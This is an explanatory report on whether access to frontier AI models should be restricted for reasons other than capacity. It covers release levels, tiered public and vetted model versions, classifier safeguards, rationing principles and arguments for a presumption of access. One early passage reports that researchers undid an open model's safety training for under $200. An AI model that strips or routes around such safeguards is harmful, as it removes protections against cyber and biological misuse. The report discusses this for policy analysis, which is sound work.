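# Should Access to AI Models Be Restricted for Reasons Other Than Capacity? The Ethical Arguments

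## How access to AI models is restricted, and on what grounds

Access to an AI model means being able to use it, and in some cases to inspect and modify it. Companies that build models have always differed in how much access they allow. They keep some models for internal use, offer others to anyone through their own websites, and let anyone download many others for free. A newer practice is to release a very capable model to the public with safeguards, and to approved organisations with fewer of them. Tanabe (2026), in *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?*, thought the supply of AI might split into two tiers, one open to everyone and one with limits on who may use it and for what. Tanabe added that customers without access to the restricted tier could fall behind competitors who have it.

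### Weights, and what a person can do with them

A language model is a program that takes in text or other data and produces a response. The quality of a model depends mostly on its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training to improve its responses. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts. The finished weights are files that cost very little to copy. A "frontier model" is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, so an unchanged model can lose that status within months.

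A model has open weights when its developer lets anyone download them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines without being monitored. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose, and share the result. Much of this is useful. A hospital can keep patient records in-house, and speakers of a small language can adapt a model that its developer never tuned for them. But the developer cannot reverse the release. Sites where people share code and models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can take a model down, which stops many casual users but does not remove the copies people have already made.

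The same freedom extends to the model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse or divert dangerous requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) collects experiments on removing these safeguards. In one, researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for under $200 of computing.

People who are allowed to run a model may not be able to afford the hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the hardware needed for Llama 3.1 405B, a later Meta model with 405 billion weights. At one byte per weight, the model needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers and electricity. Open models have grown since. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts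 with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte each, they would fill 22 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have more memory than H100s. That hardware would cost roughly $700,000 at the prices in *Beyond Release*, or about half that with heavier compression. Few individuals will ever run such a model at home, but they can rent it from any company that hosts it, and no single host can withdraw it from everyone.

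With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers. The user types into a chat page, or writes software that sends requests through an API (a programming interface), and gets back only the response. The provider can see what people ask, limit how much they use the model, cut off an account, fix a weakness for all users at once or retire the model. Toh and Jain point out that a developer loses all these powers over a downloaded copy.

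Hosted access can also be partial, so that users can use a model but not everything it can do. A filter checks each request before the model answers, or each answer before the user receives it, and can block it or send the request to a weaker model.

### The gradient of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides access to AI models into six levels, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. Public debate often uses only two categories, "open" and "closed".

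| Level | What outsiders can do | An example from those years |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know the model exists | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Gradual or staged | Use more of the system as time passes | GPT-2 (OpenAI), released in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | Send inputs and read outputs on the provider's site or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Connect their own software to the model, and sometimes fine-tune it | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
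| Downloadable | Run and alter the weights, though parts such as the training data may be missing | OPT-175B (Meta) |
| Fully open | Have everything, including data and code | BLOOM (BigScience) |

With each row down the table, outside researchers can examine the system more easily and the developer has less control over what people do with it. Solaiman described this as a tension between concentrating power in a few companies and limiting harm.

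Staged release, which makes a model available to successively larger groups or in successively larger versions, concerns when people get access, while most of the other levels concern what they get. Solaiman treated who gets access as a separate matter, because a developer can restrict who uses either a hosted model or a downloadable one. These restrictions are easier to enforce on hosted models. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted launch.

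Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, distinguish three things that a decision about access settles: which parts of a model a developer shares, what people may do with those parts, and which groups may do it. They found the idea of a spectrum helpful but worried that it suggests usefulness rises evenly along it. The worry seems fair, since a small firm that only wants its letters translated gains nothing from the weights, whereas a researcher studying how a model works inside may be able to do very little without them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses a modified version of the scale, with seven steps. It drops staged release and has separate steps for fine-tuning through an API and for downloads under a restrictive licence.

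Today's leading models cluster in the middle of the range. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a ranking from 1 September 2026 by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in which the top four models were closed and the next four were open, meaning downloadable. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Fully open models exist, including one that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers, but they are not at the top of the rankings.

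The gap between closed and open models has shrunk to months. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. It scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Raschka (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026) put it 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. General scores can hide differences in particular skills. For cyber abilities, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026). These lags matter for any restriction because someone whom one company turns away may find an adequate substitute in another model or method.

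### One model in two forms

Under tiered access, users who pass checks get a more capable or less filtered version of a model. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, for organisations it had vetted. The two had the same underlying model and the same price, $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $50 per million of output. Both also ran on hosted computers and worked through an API, so Solaiman's levels cannot distinguish them.

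In April, Anthropic had given the first model of this class only to selected defenders of computer systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Its head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, said it released a model of this class to the public in June because it had more confidence in its safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

The safeguards on Fable 5 used separate AI systems, which Anthropic calls classifiers, to detect requests in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which is the use of one model's answers to train another. When a classifier flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice. Much of the flagged work is dual-use, meaning it has legitimate purposes but could also contribute to serious harm. For example, a security engineer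 looking for a flaw to fix asks much the same questions as an attacker. When Anthropic tested Fable on offensive cyber tasks with the classifiers set to block flagged requests outright, the model made no progress on any of them.

The company deliberately made the restriction too broad. In biology and chemistry, it sent most requests, including harmless ones, to Opus 4.8 until it could better separate the harmful from the harmless. It reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, but that average is little guide to how often a particular user is affected, since a virologist might meet the restriction all day and someone drafting contracts might never meet it. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not easily tell whether Fable or a weaker model had answered them, and that the fallback rate on one of their tests, ProgramBench, was 100%.

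Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards, but with the biology and chemistry safeguards still on. For a small number of life scientists, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards and keep the cyber ones.

Both models went offline within weeks, after a US export-control order, and later came back. Anthropic has since replaced them twice. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that version 5.1 arrived on 1 September, again with Fable for general use and Mythos for vetted partners. Anthropic's accompanying *System Card* (2026), a technical report on the models' abilities and risks, describes the two as configurations "sharing identical model weights". It also reports that the public version was now allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, though the classifiers still blocked some harmless requests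 because Anthropic wanted a wide safety margin.

The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, dates from 9 November 2026. In *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says the safeguards made it possible to offer Fable to all users. The price has fallen to $8 and $40. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8 by default, while biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. Security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes. Outside the guarded subjects, the two perform almost equally. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos.

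### Who restricts access, and why

Developers make most of these decisions, since they hold the weights and write the terms of use. Cloud companies can also restrict access, because many customers reach models through them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Fable 5.2. Platforms that host downloads can remove a model. Governments can overrule all of these, as the June order did. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 but decided against it.

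They give, or could give, eight kinds of reason.

- Capacity: the provider may lack the computers to serve everyone, as when Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3, an episode that Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, describes.
- Price: the provider may charge more than some people can pay, and Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8.
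- Commercial advantage: a developer may keep weights, data or methods from rivals who would copy them, and Solaiman lists competition and intellectual property among the usual reasons for withholding parts of a system.
- Misuse: some users would turn the model to serious harm, such as attacks on computer networks or the making of biological weapons.
- Time to prepare: a delay lets defenders mend weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.
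- Uncertainty: a developer may hold back because it cannot yet tell how dangerous a model is, and Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with building frontier models while admitting, in a passage that Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces, that it was unsure how severe the risk was.
- Protection of the user: a provider may refuse or soften an answer for the sake of the person asking, and Anthropic tests its models on conversations about suicide, eating disorders and the safety of children.
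- National security: a government may want to keep a capability away from rival states, or to have it first.

One restriction can rest on several of these grounds. Anthropic presented its block on distillation as a way to stop near-frontier abilities from spreading without safeguards, and it also protects the company from competitors.

A capacity limit exists because there is too little computing power or energy to serve everyone who asks, while a chosen restriction would remain even if there were enough for all. This report is about chosen restrictions. If a provider could serve everyone who wants to use a frontier model, may the developer, a cloud company or a government still keep the model, or some of what it can do, from some of those people? If so, for which of these reasons, for how long, and who may decide?

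## Limits of capacity and limits of choice

Copying a model's weights takes nothing from the people who already have them. Economists call such a good non-rival, and recipes and theorems are other examples. But every request to run the model takes chip time and electricity, and when the chips are full, answering one person means making another wait. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the knowledge in an answer, which loses no value when more people use it, from the scarce computing power and energy needed to produce it.

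A developer can cite a shortage of chips as a reason to limit hosted access, but not as a reason to withhold a model's weights. If it published the weights, the people who downloaded them would have to supply their own hardware.

Ordinary software hardly raised this problem. In *Cut Off* (May 2026), Leicht points out that Microsoft could supply one more customer at very low cost, whereas one more user of a frontier model needs hardware that other people also want. According to Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* (April 2026), chips cost so much more than the power they use that their owners will run them all the time anyway. When a company serves one customer, it mainly gives up the chance to use those chips for another customer or its own project.

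### Sharing out too little

Suppose a provider can answer 100 requests an hour and 150 arrive. Fifty will go unanswered whatever the provider does, so users can reasonably object to how it chose which requests to turn away, but not to its turning some away that hour.

A queue is the easiest method to run because nobody has to judge why people want access. But it favors those who can arrive early or keep trying. On an API, those are the customers whose software resubmits a failed request every second.

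A lottery removes that advantage. *Selecting people randomly* (Broome 1984) is about when fairness requires a random choice. Broome's "Fairness" (1990) contains a general theory, and *Treating Broome Fairly* (Piller) sets out a reconstruction of it. Broome uses the word "claims" for those reasons to give a person a good that are duties owed to that person. Fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims call for equal treatment. Fairness in this sense is purely comparative. If two patients have equal claims to a single dose of medicine, the perfectly fair outcome is that neither gets it. Broome does not recommend throwing the dose away, because people's claims should also be satisfied. A lottery is a compromise in which one patient still goes without, but both have the same chance of getting the dose.

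Where claims differ in strength, Broome proposes a weighted lottery. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (Sharadin, 2016) explains that each person's chance of winning should match the relative strength of their claim. Critics reply that the weights are almost impossible to work out, which is a fair objection in the case of AI. A hospital may well have a stronger claim to a model than a student does, but nobody could say whether it is three times or thirty times as strong.

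AI providers can often do without a draw because computing time is easy to divide. If the 150 requests come from 50 users with three each, the provider can answer two for everyone. Unequal demands are harder to divide fairly. If three customers ask for 10, 50 and 90, cutting each request by a third gives them about 7, 33 and 60, which rewards asking for a lot. Crowcroft and colleagues mention max-min fairness, a rule that makes the smallest allocation as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Here it would give the customers 10, 45 and 45. In early 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a "compute budget" to spread access to AI, according to Tech Edition's *OpenAI CEO proposes ‘compute budget’ to widen AI access*. One version would give each person an equal allowance.

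Most providers use price. It matches demand to supply, since the provider can raise the price until 50 of the 150 requests drop out, and the income can pay for more chips. But what people will pay depends on how much money they have as well as how much they want the answer. *The equality of lotteries* (Saunders, 2008) argues that when people have equal claims, a lottery is better than an auction because it keeps out unjust influences. Saunders had in mind Brighton and Hove, an English city that had caused an outcry by allocating school places by lot. Computing power is more like school places than donated organs, because a provider can buy more chips just as a city can build another school. That makes the case for price somewhat stronger for computing power than for organs, at least if the provider spends the money on capacity.

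A provider could also put need first, or serve whoever would do the most good with the answers. These aims can conflict, since a rural clinic with no specialist may need a medical model badly, while a large research hospital might help more patients with each request. Doctors have long faced such choices. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) examines eight principles for sharing out organs and vaccines, in four groups: treating people equally, favouring the worst-off, maximising total benefit, and promoting or rewarding social usefulness. It concludes that no single principle is enough. The system it recommends gives priority to younger people who have not yet lived a complete life, and also takes account of prognosis, the number of lives saved, chance, and a person's usefulness to others.

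Priority for the young has no obvious counterpart in access to AI, but priority for people who are useful to others does, because someone who repairs software that millions of people run protects all of them. If Anthropic had been able to serve only 50 organisations when it first released Mythos, it could have cited usefulness to others to defend choosing maintainers of critical software, without calling the model dangerous.

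### The unlimited-capacity test

A restriction is chosen if the provider would still impose it with enough chips and energy for everyone who asked, assuming the model, its dangers and the law stayed the same.

A provider that can answer 100 requests but receives 150 is limited by capacity. If it receives only 60 and refuses 20 of them, the refusals are a choice, because it still has capacity for 60 more requests.

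Both can happen at once. Suppose 150 requests arrive again and the provider refuses 20 that it considers dangerous. The remaining 130 compete for 100 places, so with a lottery each has a 77% chance of an answer, up from 67%. The provider still answers 100 requests, so during a shortage a chosen restriction can move places from some people to others without reducing total use. When the provider expands to 150 places, the same rule leaves 20 of them empty. The restriction now reduces total use even though nobody has changed it, which is a good reason to review such rules whenever new capacity arrives.

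### Prices, unbuilt data centres and research

A price can reflect a shortage, a choice, or some of each. Part of it covers the chips and power that a customer's requests use, which somebody would have to pay for even if they were plentiful. Another part may keep demand within what the hardware can handle. The rest is profit. The provider with 100 places is rationing if it charges just enough to bring 150 requests down to 100. But if it charges enough to bring them down to 60, because 60 rich customers are worth more to it than 100 ordinary ones, it has chosen to exclude 40 people it could have served.

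Outsiders can rarely separate these parts in a real price. *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Mythos's price, five times that of Opus 4, may have been roughly the cost of serving so large a model on hardware that did not quite suit it, perhaps with some extra margin. It also suggests that the cost might fall to twice that of Opus 4 by the end of 2026 as better chips arrive.

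Capacity also depends on what a company decided to build a year or two earlier. Stratechery describes Anthropic as having been conservative about computing power, and quotes a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had told investors it was adding capacity "rapidly and consistently". Anthropic's customers may have faced a shortage that a bolder company would have avoided. But guessing badly about how many chips to order is different from refusing anyone access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNBC in November that it was difficult to predict how much computing the company needed, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (2026).

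It seems best to include a time limit in the test. A shortage is a capacity limit for as long as the provider would need to end it. If the shortage continues after that because the provider prefers not to end it, though it could afford to, the shortage is a choice. A company that kept supply short to hold up its prices would be making a choice from the first day.

Research is the most awkward case. Suppose the provider has 160 places but keeps 60 for its own experiments, leaving 100 for its customers' 150 requests. Under the test this is a capacity limit, since with unlimited chips the provider would run the experiments and serve everyone too. But that classification is too lenient, because the provider chose to put its own work ahead of 50 of its customers' requests and had a stake in that decision. Microsoft is open about doing something similar. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said in remarks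 quoted by Stratechery that the company gave chips first to its own products, then to research, and the remainder to its cloud customers.

This sort of shortage may grow. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), an interview published in August, covers a shift of the laboratories' computing power from serving users to training as AI comes closer to improving itself. Users have an interest in training too, since it produces the next model they will use. But a company that reserves capacity owes its customers the same kind of justification as for any other rationing, and telling them that it ran out is not enough.

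### The first restriction of Mythos

When a company has mixed motives for restricting a model, outsiders find them hard to separate, as the argument over Mythos in the spring of 2026 showed. In March, Anthropic accidentally left a draft announcement publicly accessible. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the draft described a cautious release, starting with organisations that could use the model to strengthen their own software before attackers had anything like it. The draft also gave an economic reason for going slowly. As quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a step change in reasoning*, the model was "very expensive for us to serve", and Anthropic wanted to make it "much more efficient before any general release". The draft is useful evidence because Anthropic wrote it before the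 public argument about its motives began.

After the limited launch in April, Stratechery pointed out that Anthropic was already short of computing power for its existing models, and that a narrow release would also protect its prices and make distillation harder.

The US government objected when Anthropic wanted to give roughly 70 more organisations access to Mythos, in addition to the 50 or so that already had it. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the government objected because of the risk of misuse and because it worried that Anthropic could not serve 120 organisations without making the model work less well for government users, who included the National Security Agency. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* summarises the Wall Street Journal's original report that David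 Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and other officials believed Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. New deals for computing power would take time to help.

Anthropic denied that it had a shortage. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying "Compute is not a constraint". In May, *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reported that suspicion of a shortage had grown as Anthropic's service became less reliable, although the company said its motive was purely safety. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei was still giving safety as the reason in October, when he said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months.

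These statements conflict less than they appear to, because Anthropic was talking about 70 more organisations, and a company can have capacity for 120 organisations without having enough for the public. If Anthropic's statement was true, keeping out the 70 was a choice, made largely by the government. If the officials were right, capacity was short and the government wanted its own agencies served first, much as a developer might put its own research first.

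Anthropic probably had two reasons to withhold the model from the general public, a shortage of chips and the danger it described, and either would have been enough. If it meant what it said about the danger, it would have withheld the model even without the shortage. The restriction therefore counts as a choice under the test, even if the shortage would have led to the same result that month. But the leaked draft doesn't support calling the restriction "purely" a safety measure.

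Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, examined the documents Anthropic filed in October and November before selling shares to the public. Anthropic did not disclose how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and had not yet filed its contracts to buy computing power from them. Without that kind of information, outsiders have little way to check whether a company is telling the truth when it blames a shortage for limits on access, or when it denies having a shortage.

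### How long capacity will stay short

If computing power became abundant, almost every remaining limit on access would be a choice. Crowcroft and colleagues expect computing power to be scarce instead. In their thought experiment, AI is built into ordinary phone apps. They start with 7 billion mobile subscriptions, assume that 70% are for smartphones and that 30% of those use AI, and arrive at 1.47 billion users. If each phone sends 60 requests a second at its peak, the total is 88 billion requests a second.

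The result depends heavily on the assumption that each phone makes 60 requests a second. At one request a minute, the total would be 3,600 times smaller, at 24.5 million a second, and many requests from phone apps would not need a frontier model anyway, so the figure doesn't forecast demand for the models that developers now restrict. The physical bottlenecks that Crowcroft and colleagues describe are more persuasive. Traffic from everywhere converges on a few data centres and slows down, and by one estimate they cite, an AI search can use up to a thousand times as much energy as a conventional one. They expect providers to respond by rationing access by price, subscription tier, region and institution. Crowcroft and colleagues would rather treat access to AI as a civil right, and ease the shortage by moving much of the work to smaller local centres and reusing stored results. If that would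 work, today's limits come partly from how companies have built their systems.

Falling costs would only partly relieve the shortage. Altman has said that the cost of using AI at a given level of ability drops tenfold every year, so work costing $100 today would cost $1 in two years. Leicht accepts that Mythos-level ability may soon be cheap but replies that the next leading model will not be, because the best models have kept getting more expensive to run. The shortage would therefore keep returning for people who compete with each other or defend computers against attackers, since they need the best model available at the time.

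Leicht's main argument is that shortages and chosen restrictions will reinforce each other. A company normally loses money when it turns a customer away, which gives it a reason to lift restrictions. When its chips are fully used, it loses little because it can sell the same computing power to someone else. The provider in the earlier example, with 150 requests, can refuse 20 and still fill all its places. Such a company has little commercial reason to resist restrictions that stem from security worries, fear of distillation, or a government that wants to steer access towards its own agencies and companies. Leicht expected new models to go first to US security agencies, then to trusted defenders, then to firms that pass identity checks. Most other people would get only limited products until the next generation was on its way.

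Events since May have only partly matched Leicht's forecast. The public release of Fable 5 in June gave wider access than predicted, but the model's classifiers and the export-control order that soon followed were closer to the forecast. Leicht's remedies include building many more data centres and making deals in which allied countries supply them with cheap energy in return for guaranteed access. More data centres would ease the shortage and make refusals more costly to the companies, but they would not make a dangerous model safer to release.

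### How much depends on the distinction

A shortage excuses a provider for turning away a certain number of people, but it never explains why the provider turned away those people and not others. A pharmacy that has plenty of morphine but will not sell it without a prescription is restricting access by choice. One that runs short of antibiotics and saves the last of them for the owner's friends has a capacity limit, yet it behaves worse.

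The distinction does determine which defence a provider can use. A provider with a real shortage has to show that it shared its capacity fairly, but one with capacity to spare cannot use that defence. A developer that keeps a finished model from everyone outside the company treats all outsiders with perfect fairness in Broome's sense, because they all get nothing. But if they have any claim to use the model, the developer has failed to satisfy it and needs a reason strong enough to outweigh it. Some people believe that only a lack of capacity could ever be such a reason. They need a separate argument about what people are entitled to, because the difference between a shortage and a choice does not show that they are right.

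## The argument that access should be the default

Some people think that only a shortage of computing capacity can justify denying anyone access to a frontier model. A weaker claim, the presumption of access, is that people may use a model unless whoever restricts it can justify the restriction. Both claims rule out restrictions that nobody has given a reason for, but only the weaker one can allow a restriction for a good reason other than a shortage, such as a serious danger to other people.

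### Who holds which claim

Few people defend the strong claim in writing. The closest defence is probably *Access to AI* (dmtea, 2020), a post on the forum LessWrong. It calls for a decentralised AI that everyone could use at the same price, roughly the cost of the chips. Nobody could censor it, shut it down or bar a user from it "for any reason". The post imagines a world in which Apple makes all the personal computers and can recognise people by how they type. Apple suspends a journalist after she criticises a government. She can't buy another computer, and nobody will lend her one for fear of a ban. One reader replied that AI might become an essential service but had not yet, and that people who wanted wider access should build more accessible tools instead of legislating.

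The idea appeared earlier in software. Siegel (2026) recalls arguing at MIT in the 1980s with Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement and thought source code should be free for everyone to use, learn from and improve. Source code costs almost nothing to copy, so Stallman's demand is more like a demand for open weights than one for hosted access.

Most advocates of wide access hold the weaker claim, including some who sound as if they hold the strong one. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promises "superintelligence" to everyone, with a free version for billions of people and an auction for those who want more computing power. He warns against restricting what individuals can do with AI. But he also proposes that developers give governments early access to unfinished models and help the police identify people who misuse them, and accepts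 that defenders will sometimes have more advanced models than everyone else.

Tanya Verma's essay *The Closing of the Frontier* is from April 2026, the month Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Mythos. Verma compares access to AI with access to electricity and points out that companies trained their models on everyone's data. Verma also concedes that vetting may be legitimate. This is incompatible with the strong claim that only limited capacity justifies restricting access, because a provider that vets its users will sometimes turn away people it has the capacity to serve.

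### The argument in premises

The case for the presumption combines a point about freedom with a point about waste.

1. People may use general-purpose tools without asking permission.
2. A frontier model is a general-purpose tool.
3. Excluding someone from a non-rival good costs that person something and frees nothing for anyone else.
4. A frontier model is non-rival, apart from the computing power that each request uses.
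5. Whoever imposes a cost on a person in this way owes that person a sufficient reason.
6. So whoever excludes a person from a frontier model, when there is capacity to serve them, must show a sufficient reason.

The strong claim needs one more premise, that no reason except a shortage is ever sufficient. Nothing in the list supports it.

The freedom to use general tools is mostly a freedom from interference. Anyone may use a hammer without permission, but no shop has to stock hammers. Barkley and Chinault, of the Abundance Institute, an American policy group, are careful to specify the government when they argue that people should be able to develop and use AI tools without a "permission slip". Their argument is a strong objection to a state that forbids a willing company to sell, but a much weaker one to a company that would rather not sell and may have its own right to refuse.

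The point about waste applies to companies, since a developer that turns people away while its chips sit idle makes them worse off without making room for anyone else. But it fails during a shortage, when excluding one user frees capacity for another.

Excluding someone can also benefit others even when it frees no capacity. The combination of a safe is a non-rival good, but the owner still has good reason to keep it from burglars. When a good is non-rival, scarcity is no reason to restrict it, but people may still use it to harm others.

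This makes the argument harder to use in favor of open weights. Weights fit the premise about non-rivalry almost perfectly, and better than hosted access does, but a developer can never withdraw them once they are released. A provider of hosted access can still correct its mistakes. The presumption therefore seems to cover hosted access first, and someone who accepts it there may still doubt that it extends to weights.

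### Electricity, libraries, cars and pathogens

The hardest question in the argument is whether a frontier model belongs with the tools that people may use freely. Jeremy Howard argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that nobody can make a general-purpose device, such as a computer or a pen, incapable of causing harm. He concludes that the only way to guarantee that nobody misuses an AI model is to let nobody use it directly, and to offer a narrow, tightly controlled service instead. He objects to regulation that tries to make models themselves safe, when the law could deal with how people use them.

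Howard is right that a guarantee against misuse is impossible, but few restrictions need one. Pharmacy controls on morphine do not stop all abuse, but they are worth having if they stop enough of it. The comparison with a pen also depends on the tool adding little to what a malicious person could do anyway, which is an empirical question whose answer can vary from one model to the next.

The June 2026 Carbon and Code essay *Should Everyone Get Magic Powers?* describes a dispute between people who compare advanced AI to nuclear weapons and people who compare it to electricity or the internet. Less extreme comparisons are more useful because they show which features of a tool lead societies to control it.

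Electricity is the best comparison for a presumption of access. A power company does not ask what a household wants the current for, and in many countries the law obliges it to supply anyone in its area who pays, because people can hardly live without power and usually have only one supplier. The first reason applies more to frontier models each year, as more work comes to depend on them. The second applies less, since several companies sell them and open models follow within months. Models can also give a criminal expertise, which electricity cannot. A poisoner, for example, could use one to find out why his last batch failed.

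Libraries supply expertise, and librarians lend books on chemistry without checking the borrower's motives. Unlike a book, a model that acts as an agent can suggest a correction to a user's failed experiment and carry out the work itself. The comparison with a library is therefore good for a model that explains how a known type of software flaw works, but poor for one that finds a new flaw in a hospital's network and writes the program to exploit it.

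Drivers need a licence, but anyone who passes a public test can get one, and the state does not ask where they are going. The licence mainly guards against incompetence, whereas the worst fears about AI concern people who would be very competent at doing harm. Number plates may be a more relevant comparison, since they let the police trace a driver afterwards without anyone having to approve the trip in advance.

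Societies restrict access to dangerous laboratory pathogens by default. A scientist who wants one has to show a purpose, training and a secure laboratory, and being able to pay is not enough. People accept these limits because one mistake could kill many strangers, nobody could undo it, and very few people have any use for the pathogen. Some requests to a frontier model may carry a similar risk, but millions of people have a use for the model as a whole.

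A frontier model therefore resembles all of these things, depending on the request. Using it to draft a letter is like using electricity, while using it to design a more transmissible virus is like ordering the pathogen. This suggests applying the presumption of access to each use rather than to the model as a whole. The presumption would be very strong for most uses and could give way entirely for a few. If a provider can separate the dangerous uses from the rest, as Anthropic tries to do with the classifiers on Fable, their danger is no reason to withhold the others. A provider that releases open weights can't separate them, because anyone who downloads the weights gets the whole model.

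Simple Model's *Turning Off AI Has Consequences* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal article in which Raffi Krikorian makes a similar distinction. Krikorian thinks a system of permission is a fine way to buy the very best AI, but "wildly inappropriate for the ordinary uses". These ordinary uses also resemble electricity in that people build their work around them and need to know that nobody will switch them off.

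### What people are owed for their data

Verma's point about training data could mean that companies owe the public access to their models, rather than offering it as a benefit. Companies built these models from text, pictures and code that other people produced, mostly without asking them. It seems unfair for a company to take from everybody and then sell the result only to the few people it chooses.

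The unfairness is real, but a right to use the model is an odd remedy for it. Suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, and one contributor wrote 100,000 words of that text, which is about 130,000 tokens, or one part in 115 million. If the company divided $1 billion a year among contributors in proportion to their text, this person would receive about $9 a year. That payment would settle the debt, if the amount of text is the right way to measure it, without giving anyone access to the model.

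The model would be just as good without any one contributor but could not exist if none of them had contributed, so measuring each person's contribution separately may be the wrong approach. The debt might instead be owed to the public as a whole. That fits Verma's word "everyone" better, and it supports public benefits such as taxes on the companies, free versions or wide access. But it doesn't support giving every person access to every capability. Patients whose medical records helped researchers develop a strong painkiller still need a prescription for it.

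If the right to access depended on contributing to the training data, it would also go to the wrong people. Someone who had posted millions of words online would have a strong claim, even if they were a fraudster, while a child or a speaker of a language with little writing online would have almost none.

The point about training data works better as a reply to developers. A company that says "we made it, so we decide who gets it" leaves out the people whose work the model was trained on. If it excludes people only because doing so is profitable, they can fairly answer that those profits came partly from their work. The reply is much weaker against a company that excludes people because the model is dangerous, since helping to make a dangerous thing does not entitle anyone to use it.

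### Priced out and shut out

In June 2026, Justin Murphy distinguished between being priced out of AI and being shut out of it politically. The order that the US Commerce Department issued on 12 June illustrates the difference. As Krikorian describes it, the order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models without a licence, and Anthropic turned the models off for everyone because it could not check nationalities in real time. A French company that could easily afford Fable 5 on the morning of 12 June could not buy it a day later.

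People who cannot afford a model can save up, share a subscription, use a weaker model for most of the work, or wait for the price to fall. None of these helps someone an authority has excluded, who can only ask it to change its mind. An authority can also choose whom to exclude. A high price keeps out a government's supporters and critics alike if they have the same income, whereas dmtea's journalist loses her computer because of what she wrote.

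That makes political exclusion more dangerous, though not always worse for the person excluded. A rural clinic that can never afford a model is no better off than one the law bars from using it, and a later fall in price doesn't help a patient who is ill now. Under the strong claim, a ban is wrong, and so is a price that shuts people out while chips stand idle. This is presumably why dmtea wanted the price to match the cost of the chips. People who accept only the presumption can treat the two differently, asking a company for a modest justification of its profit margin and a government for a much better one when it forbids a sale.

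### Restriction as a last resort

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025), an article for AI Frontiers, gives the most detailed version of the presumption. Brooks was responding to an apparent new consensus that the most capable models should stay closed. OpenAI had released an open model two days before a stronger closed one, and Meta had suggested that it might keep its most capable future models closed. Brooks argues that regulators should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. In Brooks's view, regulators should decide what is unacceptable by weighing proven risks against benefits.

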